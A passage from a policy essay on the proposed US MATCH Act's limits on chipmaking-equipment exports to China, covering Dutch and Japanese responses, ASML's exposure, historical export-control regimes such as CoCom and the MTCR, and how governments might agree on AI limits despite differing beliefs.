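The equipment list would include every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its "overlay", which is how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next. Overlay separates the more capable immersion machines from the older ones, so the bill would remove the distinction that lets ASML keep selling some of them. The countrywide ban would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own.

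The limits on servicing could matter as much as the limits on sales, and would take effect sooner. The definition of servicing covers in-person and remote work, including installation, calibration, repairs, software updates, training and advice.

The fourth step is an extraterritorial control, an export rule that one country applies to goods made and sold by companies in another. The United States already claims authority over foreign goods sent to China if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of their value. The bill would lower that share to zero for chipmaking equipment. It would also cover machines made with American technology, and machines containing any chip that was presumably designed or made with American tools. That probably includes every modern lithography machine. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego. If ASML ignored the rules, the United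 States could punish it or cut off its supply of American parts.

Carrying out that threat would also hurt the United States. Nvidia's chips depend on ASML's machines, and so do chip factories in Arizona, Oregon and Idaho. The sponsors presumably expect the Dutch to give in first, but an ally that doubted Washington would act might let the deadline pass.

### What the House scaled back

In April, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It kept the basic mechanism but weakened several parts of it.

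| | As introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for sales | Refused | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Refused | Required, with no explicit order to refuse |
| Immersion DUV | All machines, by name | Defined by export control numbers |
| Chinese companies | Findings name 15; very broad rules for their affiliates | No list; narrower rules for affiliates |

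The change on immersion machines may be smaller than it looks. The substitute uses an existing control number for lithography equipment but leaves out one of its technical parameters, apparently the overlay test. If so, most or all immersion machines would still be covered. The wording on servicing is also unclear. Officials would have to certify that applications "are reviewed under the same standard", which could mean that they face the same presumption of denial as sales, or only that America and its allies use the same test.

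The longer deadline of 240 days is a real concession. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about 180 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands about 215, so both would have met this deadline and missed one of 150 days. But those governments had already agreed on what to do, while the bill's deadline would start running before negotiations began. Reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days, the figure used by the bill's Senate sponsors, so the allies have reason to care which text Congress adopts.

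Both versions of the bill set a rule for deciding what to restrict, which is unusual in this debate. A machine qualifies for restriction if no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in large numbers. The first version would have applied this test on the day the bill became law. The substitute instead requires a new review every year, so officials could in principle lift the restriction on a machine once China made good ones itself. But they could not do this for machines on the bill's minimum list, which includes the most important ones. The law would expire after five years.

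This threshold concerns Chinese toolmaking, not progress in AI, so the bill would apply in the same way whether AI stopped improving or began to improve itself.

### Attached to the defence bill

As of 8 December 2026, the MATCH Act was attached to the annual defence bill but not yet law. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, thought it was too broad and needed changes first. He expected Congress to postpone the measure until 2027 if it couldn't agree on those changes in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

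In IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Senator Jim Banks argued that Jensen Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December had made the case for immediately passing export controls in the defence bill. He also cited a survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The survey question was about chips, and people who want to withhold Nvidia's best products may not want to stop Dutch engineers from repairing ten-year-old chipmaking machines.

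CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the bill conflicts with the Trump administration's aims of keeping economic relations with Beijing calm and preserving American influence by exporting technology. The bill would also leave difficult negotiations to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has lost many of the experts who conducted earlier ones and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

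### The American case

The sponsors mainly argue that controls with gaps hurt American companies without stopping China. If Applied Materials can't sell a tool to a Chinese factory but a Japanese competitor can, the factory still gets its tool and the competitor gets money to develop the next one. According to the findings in the first version of the bill, adversaries are exploiting such gaps. Both versions call for a level playing field, and the substitute would bar officials from using the extension in ways that harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

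ASML's sales partly support the sponsors' case. In October 2025, The Edge Singapore reported that a House committee had accused ASML and other toolmakers of strengthening China's chip industry and supporting its military. China accounted for 42% of ASML's sales of new machines in the quarter that had just ended, up from 27% in the quarter before. The controls had therefore left a great deal of trade untouched. But the figure would also include sales to a company that supplies Chinese carmakers, so it doesn't show how many machines helped the military.

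The sponsors also want to keep allied parts away from Chinese toolmakers, in response to the worry that restrictions will push China to build its own machines. A Chinese company trying to copy ASML's machines needs lasers, mirrors and very precise motors, and will take longer if it can't buy them from ASML's suppliers. This argument is reasonable, but no one has measured whether a shortage of parts would slow Chinese toolmakers more than a rush of new customers would speed them up.

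The bill mentions AI mainly as a reason to act. According to its findings, applications such as AI "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power", a claim that someone who holds the general-purpose technology view could accept.

### The Dutch and European case

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws. He called the matter one of national interest and thought the restrictions went "much, much too far", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). He was objecting both to Congress's authority and to the bill's scope.

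A week later parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, after a broad majority had passed a motion asking the Americans not to adopt the bill "in this form". Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reports that the letter called the chip industry the clearest example of how much Europe and the United States depend on each other, and warned against replacing partnership with coercion. The members also argued that Washington might damage the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). In Paris with French president Emmanuel Macron, prime minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise".

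Sjoerdsma then cut short a trip to the Gulf to spend two days lobbying in Washington. As Darroch reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026), he insisted that the Netherlands decides its own export controls and national security policy. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took a similar position and wants allies to settle export restrictions by consultation. The European Union can't simply take over the negotiation, because its member states still issue and enforce most export licences. An American measure aimed at ASML would therefore leave the Netherlands to face much of China's anger alone.

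The Dutch faced that anger in 2025, when they took control of Nexperia, a maker of simple chips, from its Chinese owner. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage of parts shut down Honda factories in Mexico. CSIS attributes the Dutch decision partly to American pressure, and thinks Beijing would probably use its new powers over supply chains to retaliate against the MATCH Act. The episode also shows that the Dutch are prepared to act against a Chinese company even when doing so causes considerable economic harm.

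The Dutch government has tried to convince Washington that they are on the same side. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to rely less on China for chips, AI and raw materials. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Sjoerdsma told journalists the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands. He worried that the rules on servicing could affect Dutch national security as well as Dutch companies. The government hoped that joining would persuade Congress that it didn't need the bill, but this evidently didn't persuade the bill's sponsors.

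In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both controlled exports of items outside the Wassenaar list, so CSIS makes a weaker argument on their behalf when it claims that they cannot. A fairer argument is that new rules take time and political effort, which is a reason for a later deadline.

### What ASML would lose

Press reports give very different figures for how much ASML depends on China, mainly because some use China's share of machine sales and others its share of total revenue. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives total sales of €32.7 billion, of which €24.5 billion came from machines and €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades. TrendForce reports that an ASML presentation put China at 33% of machine sales that year. That is about €8.1 billion, or a quarter of total sales, before counting any servicing in China. CSIS's figure of 27% of total revenue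 is consistent with this, and implies about €0.7 billion from servicing and upgrades in China. The common statement that China supplied a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 is therefore true only of machine sales.

The same confusion affects comparisons between years. Caixin Global (2026) gives China's share of revenue as 29% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. If the 2025 figure covers only machines, it should be compared with the 41% that Tom's Hardware gives for machines in 2024, which makes the fall eight percentage points instead of three.

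ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites a Dutch newspaper's estimate that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. That is roughly what ASML forecast in January for all its 2026 sales in China, so it should be read as a maximum. JP Morgan expected a smaller effect, cutting its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% on the assumption that Chinese demand for the company's less advanced tools would disappear.

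ASML can afford this better than it could have a few years ago. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €5 billion, more than twice the profit of a year before. The company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, and customers kept raising their forecasts. A company that can't keep up with its orders loses less when one customer leaves. (The relief is only partial, since a customer waiting for an EUV machine won't take an old immersion machine instead.)

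The wider losses are harder to estimate and would not fall only on the Dutch. China's two main memory chipmakers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's equipment. CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand from AI data centres. If the bill cut Chinese output, American companies might pay still more for memory, even if they bought none from China. Supporters of the bill who want America to build AI quickly should include this cost in C1, the loss from needless denial.

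### Japan between Washington and Beijing

Japan matters to the bill because Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion machines, and a Dutch ban without a Japanese one would give Nikon a captive market. Tokyo Electron, which makes tools for coating, deposition and etching, has more to lose, because China accounted for roughly two-fifths of its sales in the year to March 2025. IO+ also lists Canon, which makes less advanced optical lithography machines, among the companies the bill could affect.

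Japan made little mention of the United States when it explained its own controls. The economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced them in March 2023 and said that they weren't aimed at any particular country and that Japan wanted to prevent military use of the technology. Japan, like the Netherlands, could restrict sales to China without telling its public or Beijing that it was following American orders. The MATCH Act would make that much harder, because Congress would receive a public or semi-public list of allies that had failed to comply.

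China has been punishing Japan in 2026 for other reasons. Relations deteriorated in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that from 8 September, Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane had to pay deposits of up to 99.2%. Chipmakers use this gas to lay thin films on wafers, and Japan is the leading producer of its purest form. China called the measure a provisional response to unfairly low prices. It had also restricted exports of goods with military uses to some Japanese firms.

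These measures show what China could do if Japan tightened its own chip controls, although they were not a response to such controls. They could make Japan more or less willing to act. A government already under pressure may want to avoid a second quarrel. It may also conclude that China will punish it whatever it does, so joining the Americans would add less harm than it seems to. The risk from new controls is the extra retaliation they would bring, which can't be judged from the total since the Taiwan dispute began. Japan also depends on American forces for its defence far more directly than the Netherlands does, which gives it a stronger reason to avoid an open fight with Congress.

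### The same evidence about Chinese toolmakers

In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, dismissed the idea that Chinese lithography companies threatened ASML. He thought they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The same week, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up the Chinese companies' progress, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

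The two remarks are consistent, because a ban could supply the missing motivation. But an American sponsor can also cite Fouquet's remark to support a ban. If Chinese machines are still poor, the factories that lose access to ASML's machines will have no good replacement for some years, which is what the sponsors want.

CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography companies meet only about 1% of the country's needs, and concludes that the West should keep selling to preserve China's dependence. The MATCH Act's sponsors would conclude from the same estimate that the West should stop selling now, because the dependence won't last. China was clearly trying to end its dependence before the Act was introduced. In December 2025, months earlier, it adopted a rule that factories must source at least half of their equipment domestically.

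They disagree here about timing. Leverage has value only if its owner would be willing to use it, and the best time to use it depends on when AI will matter most. As with Dassen's warning, people's beliefs about AI can therefore affect how they interpret a fact about lithography, even when they don't mention AI.

### Whether the allies disagree about AI

It might seem that governments that agree on EUV must have similar views of AI, and that their dispute over DUV is therefore about money. But the decision rule shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the losses look like this:

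| | Loss from needless denial (C1) | Loss from mistaken sales (C2) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, seen from Washington | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| EUV, seen from The Hague | 20 | 300 | 6% |
| Immersion DUV, seen from Washington | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Immersion DUV, seen from The Hague | 120 | 160 | 43% |

Refusing to sell EUV machines to China sacrifices little revenue, since China never received one and ASML sells all it can make to other buyers. Refusing to sell immersion DUV machines takes existing business away from the Dutch and might provoke Chinese retaliation. It also prevents less harm, because Chinese factories already have many of these machines.

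If both governments put the probability of the superweapon view at 30%, they will agree to refuse EUV and disagree about DUV. The same will happen if Washington puts it at 60% and The Hague at 10%. Agreement on EUV therefore shows at most that neither government thinks the danger negligible, and perhaps not even that, because both could be refusing EUV for ordinary military reasons. The Dutch began refusing it in 2019, when few ministers anywhere were thinking about superhuman AI. In 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, gave parliament three aims for the DUV rules, none of which requires a view on takeoff: keeping Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoiding long-term dependence on other countries and preserving Dutch technological leadership.

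The timing of the dispute is better evidence of what drives it. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of falling loss, and METR's findings led several forecasters to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If beliefs about AI were driving policy on chipmaking machines, one might expect somebody to cite this news. Instead, the bill gained support in Washington after a scandal about Nvidia, and the Dutch campaign against it grew louder as the vote approached. Sjoerdsma's quoted objections concern jurisdiction, scope and Dutch interests, not how fast AI will advance or whether armies can use it. Prior beliefs about AI are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the public dispute, though ministers may have views they keep to themselves.

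A dispute over authority is a more plausible explanation. According to Stanciuc, the Dutch foreign ministry told POLITICO in November that its main worry was the bill's reach beyond American borders, which it called "unacceptable between partners". This fits what the Dutch government did in 2024, when it took over the licensing of two of ASML's older models after Washington claimed the right to license them. It accepted that the machines should be controlled but wanted to make the licensing decisions itself.

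The two governments would still disagree about which sales to allow even if nobody questioned The Hague's authority to decide. Once the Dutch had the power to license those models, they kept allowing some sales, whereas the MATCH Act would refuse them by default. The countries' different stakes are enough to explain this disagreement. ASML is the largest company in the Netherlands, and much of any Chinese retaliation would also fall on the country.

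Congress could find out how much each of these matters by changing its offer. It could leave all licensing to the Dutch and Japanese governments and give them a realistic deadline, which would remove most of the objection about authority. It could also reduce the difference in stakes by promising help against Chinese retaliation and compensating the toolmakers for part of their losses. The Dutch parliament's objection to the bill "in this form" leaves room for such an offer. If the Dutch government still insisted on allowing sales of immersion machines to Chinese chipmakers, it would have to defend those sales on their merits, which would include saying what it expects China to do with the chips.

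## How governments have agreed on limits without agreeing on reasons

The US and Dutch governments have both wanted to keep EUV machines out of China since 2019, and neither has had to tell the other what it expects AI to become. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of arrangement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that judges who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on the result of a case and on a narrow reason for it. If an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. Two judges might both order a landlord to return a deposit because the lease requires it, although one cares about freedom of contract and the other about protecting tenants.

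People can also agree on an abstract principle and disagree about what it requires. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech as an example. Similarly, the Dutch trade minister has said that his country and the United States both want to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but that agreement hasn't settled which machines ASML may sell.

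A government that dislikes an export limit can usually ignore it, unlike the losing side in a court case, which the court can force to comply. An agreement between governments therefore has to give each of them some reason to keep to it.

### CoCom's lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, limited what Western countries sold to communist ones from 1949 to 1994. Its members, 17 by the end, were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

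Officials met in Paris to negotiate lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. For many civilian goods, the lists gave technical limits above which the embargo applied. Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, although a CIA paper notes that no decision was binding. A government that wanted to sell a listed item for civilian use could ask the others for an exception, which they also had to approve unanimously.

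The members had different reasons for taking part. American officials sometimes wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy, while many Europeans thought trade would improve relations with Moscow. Both could agree to restrict goods that would help the Soviet armed forces. The US National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) found frequent disputes about the scope of the controls but no major disagreement over principle. Members still argued for ten years about which computers to restrict, and settled the matter only by taking the less powerful ones off the list.

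The unanimity rule made sense for adding items, since a government is unlikely to enforce a control it never accepted. But it worked badly for removing them, because one country could keep an item on the list after all the others had stopped believing in the restriction. Those other governments might then support the restriction in public while letting their companies sell the item.

### Britain and the China list

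During the Korean War, CoCom's members adopted a longer list for China than for the Soviet Union. In 1954 they cut the Soviet list heavily, which widened the gap. A British company could then sell some goods to Moscow that it couldn't sell to Beijing, although the Soviets were China's allies and could presumably pass the goods on.

The United States had its own reason for keeping the longer list. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* quotes letters that an American diplomat sent to British and French officials in November 1955. He argued that the controls put pressure on the Chinese communists and that the United States did not want to give up "this major counter without getting something for it".

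Britain first used the exceptions procedure, which gave it "some latitude", as the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told parliament in January 1957 (Hansard, 1957). By May that was no longer enough for Britain. *Trade with China* (1957), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described the British view that the difference between the lists was "farcical". After three weeks of talks, Lloyd announced on 30 May that Britain would use the Soviet list for China as well, and said he expected most of the other members to follow (Hansard, 1957). Most did, and the longer list was abandoned within the year.

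Money mattered too. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, written in June, Harold Macmillan complained about new American limits on wool imports and said Britain could not live without its exports. The United States had already banned almost all its own trade with China, so it lost nothing more by keeping the longer list.

But Britain kept enforcing the embargo on everything on both lists, and CoCom lasted another 37 years. The members shared a narrow reason for the Soviet list, which was that the goods would strengthen a hostile army. Only Washington had a reason to restrict the extra items on the China list, which was that it wanted a bargaining chip. Even President Eisenhower said a few days later that he saw little advantage in the difference between the lists. This case suggests that governments can agree on limits without a shared theory, but that they must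 all accept at least one modest reason for restricting each item.

### Milling machines for Leningrad

In 1987 American analysts discovered that new propellers had made Soviet submarines much harder to track. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make the propellers. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had previously turned the Soviets down, but agreed to sell after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment. The French government justified its companies' sales by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway.

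Enforcement became stricter afterwards. Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and hired more licensing officials. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years. The ban may have frightened other companies into obeying, but it also meant one member was punishing companies from two others. Lind and Mastanduno argue that American measures that applied inside allied countries repeatedly caused political crises within the alliance.

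The affair also shows that a list reveals little about what companies are doing. The same year, the National Academies' panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective". The Pentagon had already estimated that Soviet spying and illegal purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because its economy couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. Jeffrey Ding makes much the same point about diffusion.

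### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

In April 1987, the governments of seven large Western economies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement. Members agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Speier (1995), who helped negotiate the arrangement for the Pentagon, describes the more than four years of talks in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*.

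*A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) explains both figures. A country's first nuclear weapons are likely to be crude and heavy, so a missile that can't carry 500 kilograms would be of little use for delivering them. The 300-kilometre range matched the distances in most regions where a country might consider using nuclear missiles. It was also convenient, and the negotiators thought they could get others to accept it.

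Countries joined the regime for very different reasons. Some wanted to support the norm against spreading missiles. Ireland and New Zealand, which had little missile industry, worried that smugglers would send goods through their ports. Others hoped for easier access to foreign technology, or wanted to escape American pressure over their own exports. No member had to accept another's reason, and the regime named no common enemy.

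A physical measure helped because engineers could work out what a missile could do without agreeing on what its buyer intended. A missile can fly further with a lighter load, so the MTCR handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* tells officials to judge a missile by its inherent capability rather than its maker's description. A missile advertised as carrying 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres might well carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres and so fall under the strict rule.

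The figures nevertheless stopped matching the danger, because chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter than nuclear ones, so small missiles can deliver them. In January 1993 members extended the presumption of refusal to missiles of any size that they judged were "intended" to deliver weapons of mass destruction. This covered the new danger but brought back the arguments about intention that using figures had largely avoided.

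Drones caused the opposite problem. Some large drones exceed the limit, but American officials came to see sales to friendly countries as useful. Changing the rules would have required every member's consent, so Washington reinterpreted them on its own. In 2020 it decided to treat some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive (Janes' *US revises policy for export of unmanned aircraft*). In September 2025 it went further and began to review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports an official's explanation that the United States didn't want to leave the market to Turkey and China.

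Ozga credits the regime with helping to end Argentina's Condor II missile project and delaying India's programme, but thinks it can only slow a determined country.

### Computers that outgrew the limit

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers according to their theoretical speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The president set the limits, which varied with how much the buyer's country worried Washington. For a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, they rose as follows:

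| Date | A licence was necessary above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Congress's auditors at the GAO counted five revisions between 1993 and August 2000 (*Export Controls*, 2000), and at least two more followed by January 2002.

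In August 2000, for example, the president set the limit slightly above 26,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine of that speed to be widely available within months. Officials reasoned that nobody could control a mass-market product. That may well have been true, but GAO told Congress in February 2000 that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable" (GAO). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had also found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 increase lacked the evidence to show that such computers were uncontrollable.

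The law required the president to consider military uses as well. A government-sponsored study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines between the old limit and the new one. The president's report covered 22 applications and did not assess how any of them would affect American security.

By then buyers could get around the limit legally. Engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August limit. Running a cluster took a lot of skilled work, but people in China and India knew how to build one. MTOPS was also a poor measure of single machines, because it depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and barely reflected how fast data moved through the rest of the computer. Officials could still calculate a machine's MTOPS exactly, but they could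 no longer use the figure to judge how much computing power a foreign laboratory could assemble.

### What made a line workable

Having a measurable quantity to limit helped in all three cases, but the limits on computers show that it isn't enough. The number of suppliers mattered at least as much. The National Academies' panel thought CoCom could effectively control only goods that few friendly countries outside CoCom could make. Limits on computers became hopeless once manufacturers were making the parts by the tens of thousands.

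Members also had to find the costs bearable. Trade with the Soviet Union and its allies made up at most 10% of the CoCom countries' trade, while the longer China list lost Britain sales at no cost to the United States. A common adversary made sacrifices easier to accept but wasn't essential, since the missile regime's members agreed on limits because they shared a worry about a type of weapon.

The hardest condition to get right was the procedure for revision. CoCom and the missile regime made change too difficult, which encouraged members to evade or reinterpret the rules. The computer limits were easy to raise and ended up following the market. The National Academies' panel proposed a compromise for CoCom. Adding an item would still need unanimity, but removing one would not, and some items would drop off the list automatically unless members justified them again.

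The lack of a shared reason also starts to matter when governments revise a limit. Suppose three governments agree on a limit for computers. One wants to stay two generations ahead, another wants to prevent nuclear weapons simulations, and the third wants to restrict only what it can realistically control. When computers become ten times faster, the first will want to raise the limit and the third may want to abolish it. The second will want to keep it, because simulating a bomb takes no more computing power than before. To agree on a new limit, they will have to discuss the reasons they could ignore the first time. CoCom could take years over such an argument, but governments may have less time with AI.

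### Four ways to draw a line for AI

A government could restrict AI based on the amount of computation used to train a model, the performance of a chip, the type of machine that makes the chip, or what the finished model can do.

| Measure | Who can check it | Who supplies it | How it can lose track of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The developer, and perhaps its cloud company | A small number of large developers, some of them Chinese | Better methods produce the same ability with less computation |
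| Chip performance | Anyone who has the chip | Mainly Nvidia and AMD, with Huawei behind | Buyers link many weaker chips |
| Machine type | The maker and its engineers | ASML, and Nikon for immersion DUV | Factories get finer patterns by repeating exposures |
| Model capability | Testers with full access to the model | Many developers, including those that publish their models | Users improve the model after the test |

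Governments have already tried basing limits on training computation, which gives a clear number. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export certain unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. A fixed limit becomes less useful as methods improve. If developers needed a third as much computation each year for the same result (an illustrative rate), matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁴ four years later, far below the limit. Distillation weakens the limit further, because it lets a developer copy much of a model's ability without repeating its training.

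Limits on chip performance have repeated much of the history of the computer limits. When Washington banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022, the company sold slightly weaker versions there, the A800 and H800, and Chinese firms linked them in large numbers. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. The limit therefore raised the cost of computing power but didn't cap how much a rich buyer could assemble. A cap on the total computing power sold to China would deal with this better, but officials would have to count chips across many countries, and some are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox.

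Jeffrey Kessler's argument for relaxing the rules on the H200, that controls should evolve with technology, is similar to the argument for raising the limits in the president's reports of 2000.

A limit based on the type of lithography machine comes closest to the missile regime's line. Very few companies supply these machines, which are too large and too dependent on their makers' engineers to smuggle easily. But the Wassenaar formula ignores repeated exposures, which China's SMIC has used to make 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre chips on DUV machines. The missile negotiators faced a similar problem, because a missile can fly farther with a lighter payload, and they told officials to judge what a missile could do after that trade. A lithography rule could likewise have officials judge a machine by the finest chip that a factory can make with it in useful numbers.

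The allies do not share the costs of machine controls evenly. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the Soviet Union was a minor one for most CoCom members. The allies also see the threat differently, since the Netherlands is far from China and Japan has a territorial dispute with it. They have no equivalent of CoCom's Paris meetings, where decisions applied to all members at once. Washington announced its 2022 rules months before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese factories used the time to stockpile machines.

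Capability is the most direct measure of a model's danger, but it is also the hardest to turn into a rule. Mythos, for example, completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks in only some of its attempts. A treaty that restricted models "able to carry out" such an attack would have to specify how many successes count, how much time and money the model gets, and what tools it may use. No one can force a rival government to hand over its best model for testing. And if a test shows that a model is dangerous after its developer has released it for anyone to download, officials can't take it back.

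Governments could combine two of these measures. They could use a limit on training computation, lowered regularly as methods improve, to decide which models to test, and use the test results to decide which ones to restrict. They would still need to agree on a narrow reason for the restrictions, and hacking may be the best candidate. Lawfare, which criticizes the chip controls, and Chris McGuire, who defends them, both take that danger seriously. They could support the same limit on models that pose it while still disagreeing about selling chips to China.

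## Attempts to find shared cruxes

Even if governments agreed to limit dangerous hacking models, they would still disagree about whether to sell chips to China. Several groups have tried to address such disagreements directly by looking for a claim that would change both sides' minds.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, developed a method for finding shared cruxes called double crux. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes the aim as taking two people who disagree about one statement and finding a second statement that they also disagree about and that is crucial to both their beliefs about the first. They can then investigate the second statement together instead of repeating their conclusions.

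Suppose one official wants to sell H200 chips to China and another wants to refuse. They start by replacing a vague question, such as whether the sales help China, with a specific one, and then each looks for the claims their own view depends on. The first official believes the sales would delay a good Chinese alternative by several years, and the second believes they wouldn't. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about this, the claim is a double crux, and they can study Chinese chipmaking instead of arguing about the H200.

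Many pairs of people who disagree have no shared crux, meaning a claim on which both of their positions depend. For example, evidence about the future of Chinese chipmaking might change the mind of one official but not of another who mainly wants to slow Chinese missile design over the next two years.

The method also works best when people want the same thing. One example from Dan, a CFAR staff member, is two co-founders who disagree about what their startup should focus on. Both want the company to succeed, so either would be glad to discover a mistake early. Nvidia and a security agency have no comparable common goal, and neither do Washington and Beijing.

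### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree* seems to offer a stronger reason for hope. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

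To prove this, let M be the set of all situations consistent with what is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's private information divides M into pieces. That person's probability for the claim, q₁, is common knowledge, so it is the same in every piece, and the average across M is also q₁. The same reasoning gives an average of q₂ for the second person. With a shared prior, both averages equal the probability of the claim given M, so q₁ = q₂.

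Exchanging estimates can do more than lead analysts to split the difference. For example, two analysts might both give the superweapon view a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each then privately reads an independent report that is four times as likely if the view is true, which raises each estimate to 50%. When they share their new estimates, each learns that the other also saw supporting evidence, so both multiply the odds by four again and reach 80%, even though their estimates already matched.

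Sabien's *Double Crux*, in the version written for CFAR's handbook, lists Aumann's theorem among the concepts behind the technique, though the handbook labels the account preliminary. The theorem's assumptions are very demanding. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, an article about groups in which any one member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that whatever stops people from sharing data can also stop them from making their honest estimates common knowledge.

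People in AI policy often start from very different priors and have trouble sharing evidence or trusting each other's reports, and both problems are severe. A sceptic with a prior of 2% can attribute a believer's estimate of 77% to the believer's prior of 40%, rather than to evidence the sceptic hasn't seen. Officials can't describe secret evidence, and outsiders can't be sure whether an agency is reporting its real estimate or one that helps its budget. Aumann's agreement theorem also assumes that both people are rational and know this about each other, but few people in Washington would accept that their opponents are rational.

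Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would equalise only the probabilities. Governments with different thresholds could still disagree about immersion DUV machines.

### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin was much less hopeful. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), he argued that arguments work only when people share a large background of beliefs and commitments. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe, for example, can usually agree on a test. Fogelin thought argument could not resolve deep disagreements, such as the one over abortion, where people lack that background. He stressed that the people on each side might be well informed, consistent and unbiased, so the trouble isn't motivated reasoning.

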